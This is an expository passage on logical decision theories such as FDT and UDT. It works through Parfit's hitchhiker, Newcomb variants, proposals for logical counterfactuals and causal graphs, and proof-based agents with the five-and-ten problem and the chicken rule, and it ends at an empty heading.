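Self-knowledge can also come from outside the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot force her to pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

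CDT and EDT agents both refuse, because paying now costs $1,000 and gains them nothing. If they can foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

In a March 2026 LessWrong post, *Operationalizing FDT*, Vivek Hebbar used the problem to define a logical do-operator. Pearl's do-operator sets a variable in a causal graph. For an action, it cuts the links into the action node and then conditions on the action. We could add a step in which the agent first forgets the value of everything downstream of the action. For a physical action this would make no difference, because everything downstream lies in the action's future and the agent cannot have observed it yet.

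In a graph of logical dependence the extra step does make a difference. The hitchhiker's decision node is "my algorithm pays", and "I am in the city" is downstream of it, because the driver brings her only if she expects payment. Yet the hitchhiker has already observed that she is in the city. There are therefore two separate choices to make, which give four operators:

| | Keep what she has observed downstream | Forget what is downstream |
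|---|---|---|
| **Cut the links into the decision** | Cut only: refuses to pay | Cut and forget: pays |
| **Leave those links in place** | EDT: refuses to pay | Forget only: pays |

We can check the results with Yudkowsky and Soares's numbers. Suppose the agent forgets that she is in the city. If her algorithm pays, there is a 99% chance that the driver believes her and she loses $1,000, and a 1% chance that she is left to die:

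Expected loss from paying = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

If her algorithm refuses, there is a 99% chance that the driver sees through her and a 1% chance of a free ride:

Expected loss from refusing = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

So she pays, and with these stakes she would pay whenever the driver's accuracy was above about 50.03%. If she instead takes the observation into account, paying would only lose her $1,000, so she refuses.

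The dispute is about the $10,000 of the $10,990 that is for a death in the desert, which the agent knows did not happen. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent should not count it when she decides at the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to pay if they had the chance beforehand, and that it should be rational to act as they would have bound themselves to act. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent's advice to herself can change once she is safe.

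Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In both cases, the agent receives a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor expects her to give up $1,000 after seeing that she has received it. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the framing, since one story is about death in the desert and a debt to a rescuer, and the other is about money left in a box.

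The FDT agent needs no separate step of forgetting what she sees, because she never conditions on it. If she supposes that her function returns "two boxes" on seeing a full box, then in that hypothetical she is probably looking at an empty box, so a different output of her function determines what she does. She values one-boxing at $990,010 rather than $990,000 because there is a 1% chance that the predictor errs and leaves box B empty, in which case she sees that it is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

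She can still use ordinary observations. If she sees rain, she considers what her function should return for that observation. That output controls her action only in worlds where she sees rain, so only those worlds affect the comparison between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home.

### How to forget a fact and keep its links

Hebbar's operator depends on a graph of what is downstream of the decision, and on the agent's ability to forget one fact without forgetting another. The hitchhiker must forget that she is in the city but remember that the driver takes her there only if her algorithm pays. If she forgot both, she would have no reason to pay.

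An agent who must ignore something she saw could go back to her beliefs from before she saw it. Ignoring something she proved is harder, because she may have learned both the fact and its connection to her decision from the same proof. Hebbar leaves this problem open, and mentions restoring an earlier state of the agent or erasing particular arguments as crude methods that might work in practice.

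Hebbar's full recipe goes further and requires the agent never to update on observations at all, because updating can make it count its copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember the other waking. Under one well-known rule, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because it involves twice as many wakings. An EDT agent who follows this rule also counts the winnings from both wakings, since she makes the same bet each time. She therefore counts the second waking twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1 on tails, even though the coin is fair. Hebbar expects FDT to have the same problem, because it also treats what many copies do as the result of one decision.

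If the hitchhiker never updates on being in the city, she has nothing to forget when she gets there. So in the full recipe, forgetting seems to matter only for facts the agent reaches by argument. Hebbar admits that the ban also has an awkward consequence, which is that the agent may learn from a sum she does in her head but not from the same sum on a calculator's display, because reading the display is an observation.

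### Whether to cut the links into the decision

The hitchhiker's problem does not show whether the agent should cut the links that run into her decision, since she pays either way once she has forgotten where she is. To distinguish the two operators under which she pays, Hebbar uses a logical version of the blackmail letter about termites. Early in life, before she has heard of updateless reasoning, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. According to Hebbar, the agent burns the $10 if she only forgets, but not if she also cuts the links.

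If the links stay in place, supposing that she burns the money gives her evidence about whatever determines her decision, and that evidence, together with the proof, implies that she will live. If she cuts the links, her probability of dying is the same whether or not she burns the money, so burning it only costs her $10.

The example needs a proof because a letter would not distinguish between the operators. The blackmailer sends the letter partly because of what the agent would do on reading it, so the letter depends on her decision and both operators discard it. Once she ignores the letter, paying is no evidence about the termites, so she refuses to pay under either operator.

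It is doubtful whether a proof about the agent's own act can avoid being downstream of that act in the same way. Hebbar lists several possible responses to the example. One is to reject it, because it is hard to see how an agent who never updates on observations could deduce such a claim unless burning the money had some logical influence on her death. Another is that she burns the money because doing so is good evidence. A third is that she refuses, either because she would have committed to refusing before she found the proof, or because burning money does not cause anyone to survive. Hebbar does not choose among them and considers it unclear which operator is better. An agent who leaves the links in place also seems more likely to cooperate with distant agents merely because their choices correlate with hers.

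Drescher's problem gives the agent a reason to cut the link from the values of her actions to her choice. She chooses by comparing those values, so if she leaves the link in place, supposing that she takes action 6 raises her estimate of what action 6 is worth. Cutting the link leaves the estimate unchanged. An agent who is certain of her own code also has a reason to cut the link from that code to her output. She gives A() = 10 a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined unless she cuts the link or becomes less certain of her code.

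### Facts that the decision does not affect

Some facts that an agent might want to ignore do not depend on its decision. In *logical counterfactual mugging*, a predictor uses a distant digit of π in place of a coin. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent works out that the digit is even, and the predictor asks for the $100.

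Before doing the calculation, the agent considered each parity equally likely. At that point, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that she knows the digit, she is certain to lose $100 by paying.

No decision of hers affects the digits of π, so after forgetting what is downstream she still knows the digit and refuses to pay. Hebbar accepts that this version of FDT pays only with a separate commitment to *logical updatelessness*, which means choosing the policy that looked best before one had worked out certain logical facts. CDT and EDT need the same addition, but Hebbar concedes that needing it makes the construction less attractive than one that could replace such commitments.

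The addition also brings back the question of how much the agent should ignore. If she ignores one digit of π, she can still calculate that paying was worth $4,950. If she ignored all of her mathematics, she could not calculate what either policy was worth.

### Erasing knowledge to make the choice consistent

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong wants the agent to compare only situations that could occur without contradiction. Leong asks what knowledge the agent must erase so that there is more than one such situation to compare.

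Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. An agent who sees $1,000,000 in box B can infer that she will take only that box, so only one choice is consistent with what she knows. Leong erases what she knows about her decision, which means also erasing the sight of the money. She could then be an agent who takes only box B, sees it full and receives $1,000,000, or one who takes both boxes, sees box B empty and receives $1,000. The first does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing.

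Leong acknowledges a gap in this account of the problem. The predictor's rule concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but a perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent who would take both boxes. Leong's solution is to have the predictor consider how the agent responds to an input that represents this situation, even though the situation cannot occur.

Erasure also removes the kind of inference that Drescher described. If an agent offered $5 or $10 knows that she maximises utility, taking the $10 is the only option consistent with what she knows, so she has nothing to compare it with. Leong has her forget everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. She can then compare different values of p and choose p = 0. Leong sees no loss in this, because the agent can choose without knowing that she maximises utility.

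Sometimes the agent needs the knowledge about herself that she has erased. Leong imagines that an agent who takes one transparent box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. The value of taking both boxes depends on whether she will go on to pick the $10 million, but she has erased her reason for expecting to. Leong proposes treating all three decisions as one policy. The best policy that begins with one box is worth $1,002,000, and the best policy that begins with both is worth $10,001,000, so she should take both.

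On this approach, the agent supposes that a different function has replaced her own, both in herself and in every process linked to her, rather than supposing that her own function returned something it does not return. The replacement returns the supposed output and resembles her own function in ways that Leong does not specify. Those resemblances determine what she keeps and erases, so the informal scheme does not yet answer the question that belief contraction left open. Leong nevertheless concludes that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there was no decision problem. Leong also regards the rules that stop proof-searching agents from proving their own action as tricks for acting as though one had forgotten.

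The LessWrong user reavowed, who also wants to compare only consistent situations, objects that the agent need not forget seeing the full box. She can keep the observation if she allows that she might be inside the predictor's simulation. She then can't infer from seeing a full box that the real box is full, since the predictor would show a simulated agent a full box to find out what she does.

This can work even if the agent thinks she is probably real. Suppose she cares about the money that the real agent receives. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth roughly $1,000,000. She should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about 0.1%. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar idea to explain why an agent might refuse a blackmailer whose threat she has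 already seen. They suggest that, in a sense, she acts as if she can't tell whether she is really observing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

Leong had already considered the possibility of a simulated agent but doubted that it covers every case, because a predictor may work out what someone will do from general reasoning without running a complete simulation. If the predictor used a page of notes about the agent, there is no simulated agent who sees a full box. An agent who knows the prediction was made this way can be sure that she is the real one, so she still needs a reason to set aside what she sees.

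## Finding what else changes with the decision

An agent who supposes that A() returns "defect" has to work out what else would be different. Any exact copy of A() would also return "defect", which settles the twin dilemma but not a case where the other person only resembles her.

### A graph with a node for the decision function

Soares and Fallenstein tried to extend Pearl's causal graphs to such cases. A *logical graph* has nodes for algorithms as well as for physical events, and an arrow means that one node directly influences another. An agent using a logical graph sets the node for A(), rather than the node for her act as a CDT agent would, and follows the arrows from it to every event that A() helps to determine.

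Levinstein and Soares draw a graph of this kind for Newcomb's problem. With A() as the agent's decision function, it looks like this:

```
         ┌──> Act ────────────────────┐
  A() ───┤                            ├──> Payoff
         └──> Prediction ──> Box B ───┘
```

If the agent sets A() to "one box", her act and the prediction both change, and the prediction changes what is in box B. A CDT agent sets Act, which has no arrow to Prediction, so the contents of box B don't change.

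A logical graph can also represent an imperfect match. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two arrows lead to the opponent's choice, one from A() and one from a random variable X, which determines whether he matches her. Her expected payoffs are:

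Cooperate = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

So she cooperates, as she would with these payoffs whenever the chance of a match was above 75%. If her graph lacked the arrow from A(), she would treat the opponent's choice as fixed, and defecting would look better by exactly 1.

The method gives her clear advice once she has a graph, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no procedure for building one. CDT has a milder form of this problem, because someone has to decide which transistors or neurons in a detailed physical model of an agent make up "the action". A logical graph also requires someone to identify the algorithms that those parts carry out. The agent would need to recognise that her opponent runs the same algorithm even if his version is disguised or written in another programming language. No method can succeed in every case, because no program can decide, for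 every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. A method that detected every copy would still miss the opponent who matches her 80% of the time.

We also lack a rule for how a change spreads from one algorithm to another. An algorithm that consults A() and usually copies its answer clearly changes when A() does. It is less clear what happens to an algorithm that correlates with A() without referring to it, or to an agent who relies on an imperfect model of A(). Soares and Fallenstein point out that such a rule would make the graph unnecessary. The whole environment is an algorithm that contains the agent, so we could use the rule to work out how a different output of A() would change the environment's result. A logical graph records which things depend on A(), but we need another way to find those dependencies.

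### Reading the arrows from probabilities

In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar uses an agent's uncertainty about mathematics to look for causal links between logical facts. Statisticians can often recover part of a causal graph by checking which variables are independent of each other, and which become independent or dependent given the value of a third. Hebbar thinks the same test can define causal links between logical facts.

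For example, suppose someone has not calculated the millionth digit of π or of e, and thinks each is equally likely to be odd or even. For her the two digits are independent. If she learns that they are not both even, her probability that the digit of π is even falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If she then learns that the digit of e is even, it falls to 0. So the digits become dependent once she learns that the claim "both are even" is false. Only one graph with two arrows fits this pattern, and its arrows run from each digit to that claim.

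Hebbar makes three proposals for applying the test. The most general uses the agent's existing model of the world. An agent with limited computing power must often act before she has worked out every relevant fact, so she needs joint probabilities for logical facts anyway, and she can test these for independence. But the test stops working once she knows the answers. If she has calculated the digit of π, she gives its value probability 1, and a claim with probability 1 is independent of everything. She therefore has to return her model to a state in which she did not know the digit, and Hebbar leaves open how to do this.

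It also matters how far back she goes. If she goes back to before she understood that a predictor had read her code, she will find no link between her output and the prediction. If she doesn't go back far enough, she will still know what both are.

Hebbar next proposes using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes for longer. The agent could use the probabilities from an earlier step, which gives a precise meaning to returning to past ignorance. Hebbar offers this only as an obvious extension and does not say which step to use, though different steps could produce different graphs.

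The remaining proposal avoids artificial ignorance by comparing arguments instead of probabilities. It uses *algorithmic mutual information*, which measures how much two strings have in common. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, then up to small corrections:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the length saved by describing x and y together. Hebbar applies the measure to heuristic arguments, which support a claim without necessarily proving it. Loosely, two facts are connected if a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. For two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048, the working is the same, so the arguments overlap completely. The arguments still overlap after the agent has accepted them, so she can draw the graph even when she knows all the facts.

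Hebbar would still want to check that these graphs match our intuitions about which facts cause which. Also, no program can compute K for every string, and a fact can have many supporting arguments, so we need to know which ones to compare. Long arguments about unrelated facts may also share a lot of ordinary arithmetic, which would connect those facts unless the measure discounts common background.

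More than one graph may fit the right probabilities, and the choice between them can change the decision. Suppose the agent faces the opponent who matches her 80% of the time, and thinks A() is equally likely to return "cooperate" or "defect". Her probabilities then fit two graphs equally well, one in which the opponent's choice depends on A() and X, and one in which A() depends on the opponent's choice and X. In the first graph, she should cooperate, because her expected payoff is 1.6 if she cooperates and 1.4 if she defects. In the second, setting A() doesn't change the opponent's choice, so she should defect.

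The ambiguity disappears if she starts out 70% confident that A() returns "cooperate". The opponent then cooperates 70% of the time when he matches her and 30% of the time when he does the opposite, so his choice correlates with X but hers does not. Only the graph in which his choice depends on hers fits these probabilities.

Hebbar acknowledges that several graphs can fit one distribution, but expects this to matter little because real situations involve many variables, and some relation among them will probably show that one fact does not cause another. That may be right, though the textbook problems that divide decision theorists have few variables. Hebbar also holds that patterns of independence are all there is to causation, or at least all of it that he cares about. This is harder to accept when two graphs agree on every probability but recommend opposite acts. One step of his recipe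 for applying FDT still relies on intuition, though he says a proper formalisation would not need it.

### How similar is similar enough?

Hobson asks what the world looks like if a logical decision theorist defects in a prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps the only others who defect are her exact copies and anyone running a detailed simulation of her. Perhaps everyone who follows a logical decision theory defects in such dilemmas. Or perhaps even early humans defected against one another and died out. Hobson complains that the work he has seen covers only exact simulations of an agent and agents who are nothing like her.

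Limiting the change to exact copies would at least be clear, and it fits Levinstein and Soares's notation. Their node stands for FDT's output for a particular set of probabilities and a particular graph. If a colleague follows FDT with slightly different beliefs, her choice is FDT's output for different inputs, so the notation doesn't link it to the agent's choice.

But this limit would exclude most predictors, and Levinstein and Soares do not want it. In one of their cases, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be, and she can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death knows nothing about how she thinks and looks her up in a reliable appointment book. Levinstein and Soares still hold that the entry depends on her decision procedure, so she would meet Death in either city and should stay and save the dollar.

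Yet they deny that a prediction based on eye colour depends on A(). A predictor can look at either the book or her eyes without simulating anyone. The difference is that if she had decided otherwise, the book would have had a different entry, but her eyes would still have been blue. This seems right, but it is a judgement about what depends on A(), and we wanted a theory to supply those judgements.

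Most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithm, as the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A predictor may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Or she may have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, expecting the agent to find it hard to leave behind. FDT therefore seems to recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although recommending one-boxing was supposed to be one of its main attractions.

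Several people who commented on the essay accept two-boxing in these cases, since the agent's choice doesn't change a prediction based on nationality. Abram Demski, who works on logical decision theories, suggests there could still be a weak link. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and this helps explain why one Scottish agent takes both boxes. If we suppose instead that she takes one box, those 10% might do the same.

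Whether such a link matters depends on the predictor. If the chance that she fills box B equals the share of Scots who take one box, an extra 10 percentage points is worth $100,000 to the agent, far more than the $1,000 in box A. If she only considers what most Scots do, and a large majority already take one box, the extra 10 points don't affect whether she fills box B, and the agent should take both boxes.

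MacAskill also objects that FDT needs a sharp line between mere correlation and prediction, where none exists. In his example, a physical condition makes people take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts money in box B. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so FDT recommends two-boxing. The mechanism then gradually becomes more sophisticated until it is a full predictor. At some point FDT switches to recommending one-boxing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change should reverse what it is rational to do.

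Commenters reply that a gradual change often reverses a decision. If one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, a guest should eventually book the other. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better as long as it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the link weakened gradually, the advice would reverse at that threshold, where the two options are almost equally good. But if a process either is an instance of A() or is not, the value of an option can jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the comparison with hotel prices fails.

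### Which function a physical process computes

Everything so far assumes there is a fact about which function a person or machine computes. MacAskill denies this. He imagines a foreign calculator that differs from an ordinary one only in its minus signs. It shows −7336 where the ordinary one shows 7336, and it leaves out the minus sign where the ordinary one shows a negative number.

If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator returns the negative of the sum, so it computes a different function. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in a different notation. MacAskill holds that the calculators are only two physical processes, and that which functions they compute depends on how we read their displays. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so FDT would recommend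 taking one box on one reading of the simulation and two boxes on another.

The example may not show this much. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 had a different value. The ordinary calculator would show something else, and so would the foreign one, because its display depends on the sum whether we describe it as adding or as adding and then reversing the sign. An FDT agent likewise needs to know whether the prediction depends on her output, and a predictor who records every choice in reverse still has a record that depends on her choice. This reply requires a way to trace changes from one function to another, but that is easy in this case.

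MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if we can map its physical states onto the steps of the computation, and there are usually many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the structure of FDT's algorithm. An agent that supposed a different output would then have to suppose a different economy as well as a different prediction, and would count irrelevant gains and losses. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and regards the problem as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities, but concedes that extra indeterminacy is still a drawback.

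A stricter account of computation might exclude the economy. Some accounts require more than a mapping, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that it is difficult to say what distinguishes a calculator from a rock. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) argues that a system implements a computational model only if the model accurately describes it, which requires the system to move reliably between states as the model's instructions specify. An economy that matched FDT's steps by coincidence would presumably fail this test, because it would not have followed them from a different starting point. The foreign calculator would pass both this test and the looser mapping test.

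*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, asks whether we can relabel the inputs and outputs of one function f to get another function g, rather than trying to define when two algorithms are the same. The relabelling φ must satisfy φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for the inputs that matter. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs. The agent follows CDT unless she finds an exploitable match, meaning one that she expects to gain by acting on. Nobody has proposed an exploitable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so she can ignore the economy.

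When an agent makes a single choice between two options, we can match her to any process with two possible results by relabelling those results. We therefore depend almost entirely on the requirement that the match be exploitable to rule out spurious matches. The post rejects a match between her choice and a gene that predicts it, because we would need a scenario in which the gene changed with her decision. This is sensible, but again relies on knowing what would change. The post admits to using human judgement to settle such questions, and defends this as a shortcut to facts that a capable enough agent could discover for herself.

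### Formal models that start from the links

Two recent formal treatments make progress by including the links in the description of a problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a second layer of nodes to Pearl's graphs. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism* node, which determines how that variable responds to the others. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule R, which specifies an act for each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to the prediction's mechanism node.

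With D for the act, o for what the agent has observed and U for utility, CDT and FDT evaluate options as follows:

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), o]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT sets the rule instead of the act and does not condition on the observation.

The extra layer helps with one part of drawing the graph, which is avoiding loops. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the prediction before she acts. If the prediction depends on her act, the arrows form a loop, and an agent who takes one box only when the million is missing would prove any predictor wrong. If the prediction depends on R instead, there is no loop, because the predictor only has to work out what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

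The graphs do not determine what it means to set R, however. MacDermott and colleagues give two readings of the twin dilemma, in which both players run the same source code:

```
Physical:  source code ──> my policy ──> my act
           source code ──> twin's policy ──> twin's act

Logical:   my policy ──> my act
           my policy ──> twin's policy ──> twin's act
```

On the physical reading, setting an agent's policy changes how the code compiles only on her machine, so her twin's choice stays the same and she should defect. On the logical reading, it changes how the code compiles everywhere, so she should cooperate. The readings agree about Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to the agent's own policy. An agent who sets R on the physical reading therefore takes one box but defects against her twin. She needs the logical reading only when her choice is linked to another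 agent's by a shared origin and nobody has examined her.

MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem". A CDT agent could in principle learn her graph from an experiment that assigns acts at random to similar agents. For FDT, we can imagine all copies of a program compiling differently, but nobody yet knows how to discover from observation or experiment what would follow. They conclude that finding out would require something like a formal theory of logical causality, a gap that Soares and Fallenstein had described eight years earlier. MacDermott and colleagues think an updateless version of EDT would probably be an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only observed associations.

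*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also works with associations. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and predict their own actions and observations. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what others will do, as it is for EDT. Two agents are *functionally similar* if their policies share information, either statistically or in the algorithmic sense that Hebbar applies to arguments. Such similarities arise, for example, when two systems come from the same base model or reach the same solution independently.

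An *embedded equilibrium* is a stable pattern of behaviour that is optimal once we take the agents' true similarities into account. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal with the others' strategies held fixed. With the payoffs used earlier, two players in a Nash equilibrium defect and get 1 each, whereas identical agents who take their similarity into account cooperate and get 2 each. An agent who considers her opponent similar but not identical should cooperate if she expects a match with probability above 75%, just as in the logical graph. But here the probability comes from her beliefs, and she never asks what would happen if A() had returned something else.

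Meulemans and colleagues also define a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given her own beliefs about the similarities. They prove that their agents come close to such an equilibrium over time if each gives some initial probability to the universe she actually lives in. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium proper.

These results assume the similarities, but the paper also shows that some similarity follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description covers both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose initial beliefs favour universes with shorter descriptions (a *Solomonoff prior*) always finds some mutual information between her own policy and her environment. The mutual information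 could still be too small to affect a decision, since a match only slightly better than chance falls well short of 75%. It also doesn't distinguish the twin's choice from the termites in the blackmail problem. Both can correlate with what the agent does, but FDT's defenders want her to act only on her link to the twin.

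## Working out the consequences by proof

An agent would not need a graph of logical dependence if it could prove what follows from each of its possible outputs. Soares and Fallenstein turned to this method after their logical graphs. We can write a world, including the agent, as a program. Any proof of what that program returns has to account for every copy and predictor of the agent in that world, so nobody has to identify them beforehand.

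### An agent that proves what its actions lead to

The agent has the source code of its own decision function A(), which returns an action, and of a world program U(), which returns a payoff and can run A(). It also has a formal theory for proving things about programs, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For each action a, it looks for a proof of "if A() = a, then U() = u", where u is some payoff. It then returns the action with the highest payoff it has found.

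In a LessWrong post from 2011, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a program of this kind. (UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.) With 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes, the program is in essence:

```
def U():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0               # prediction
    return box_B if A() == 1 else box_A + box_B      # choice
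```

The program runs A() twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If A() = 1, box B contains $1,000,000 and U() returns $1,000,000. If A() = 2, box B is empty and U() returns $1,000. PA can prove both statements from the code of U() alone, because A() returns the same thing every time it runs. The agent finds the two proofs, compares the payoffs and takes one box. It never considers taking both boxes and finding box B full, the case that tempts a CDT agent, because A() would have to return 1 for the prediction and 2 for the choice.

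The agent can also handle some disguised copies of itself that a simple search for copies would miss. If someone rewrites the predictor's copy of A() in another programming language, the proofs get longer, but they still exist as long as PA can prove that the rewritten program returns the same output as A().

Soares and Fallenstein use a slightly different search. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the twin dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it starts with 3. It can't prove that cooperating yields 3, and it can't prove that defecting does, because a twin running the same program would also defect. It moves on to 2, proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

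### The five-and-ten problem

The "if" in these statements is the *material conditional* of ordinary logic: "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if A() returns 1, "if A() = 2, then U() = 1000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 42" are both true. The agent chooses well only if it finds conditionals like the first and never acts on ones like the second.

The *five-and-ten problem* shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so U() returns whatever A() returns. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment, gives a version in which the agent spends a long time looking for a proof that the $5 is the better choice. Such a proof would show that taking the $5 leads to some payoff x, taking the $10 leads to some payoff y, and x is greater than y. The agent takes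 the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

We would expect the search to fail, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that it succeeds. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Löb's theorem therefore implies that PA proves this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional only means that a proof of P in PA can be trusted, and one might expect PA to prove that for every statement.

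Now let P be the statement "If A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0." The bad proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search is long enough to find the proof, so A() returns 5.
3. U() returns whatever A() returns, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of P is true because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true.
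6. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its reasoning is valid, and everything it has proved is true. "Taking the $10 leads to $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it has proved P. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. Searching for longer doesn't help, since that makes the agent more likely to find such a proof. Some uncertainty about the situation may not help either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason in the same way about that 95%.

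### Which proof comes first

The agent in this example treats its two actions differently, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. An agent that treated them more equally would look for any proof that gives a payoff for each action, then take the action with the higher payoff, so its choice would depend on which proof it found first.

If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But suppose we replace U() with a program that provably returns the same payoffs and is much harder to analyse. According to *Embedded Agency*, this makes the proof of the bills' values longer but barely lengthens the spurious proof, which can bypass the complications in U(). The agent then finds the spurious proof first.

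In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) traces the danger to what PA can prove about the agent's search. Step 2 of the bad proof moves from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof". If the agent accepts the first payoff it can prove for each action, this step requires PA to prove that no proof of a different payoff comes earlier. PA can't always do so. If it could, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

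Readers of Slepnev's post suggested ways to recognise a spurious conditional. One was to reject "if P, then Q" when the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q on its own. Someone replied that this test would fail if we changed the formal system so that some proofs became longer than others. Another suggestion was to trust a conditional that PA can prove without using the source code of A(), as it can for the Newcomb program. The reader who proposed this suspected that some good conditionals would not pass, which seems right because an agent may have to examine its own code to recognise a disguised copy of itself.

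### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a repair that does not require telling good conditionals from bad ones. Before looking for any payoffs, the agent checks, for each action, whether its theory proves that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action at once. Slepnev and Nesov call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves first.

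If a theory S proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent takes it, so S has proved something false. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, so there is no action that a sound S can prove the agent won't take. A sound S also can't prove which action the agent takes, since it would then prove that the agent won't take the others.

The rule also gets rid of spurious payoffs. Suppose S proved that taking the $10 leads to $0. S also proves, from the code of U(), that taking the $10 leads to $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which a sound S can't do. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes the $10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that his agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

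The argument applies to a search with no limit on the length of proofs. An ordinary program would search forever if no proof existed, so Slepnev gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually halts. The agent can use the oracle to check whether a statement has a proof.

The oracle also allows the agent's choice to be a fixed mathematical fact that S does not prove. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, by tracing each step of its run, so an ordinary agent's choice is always provable. An agent with an oracle is not an ordinary program, so its choice may not be provable this way. We can work out that the agent takes one box because we assume that S is sound, but S can't prove its own soundness.

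The construction gives "the best action" a clear meaning in a deterministic world. The agent always takes whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one. The payoffs have to be numbers the agent can compare. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains that the algorithm works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general.

### What the agent should try first

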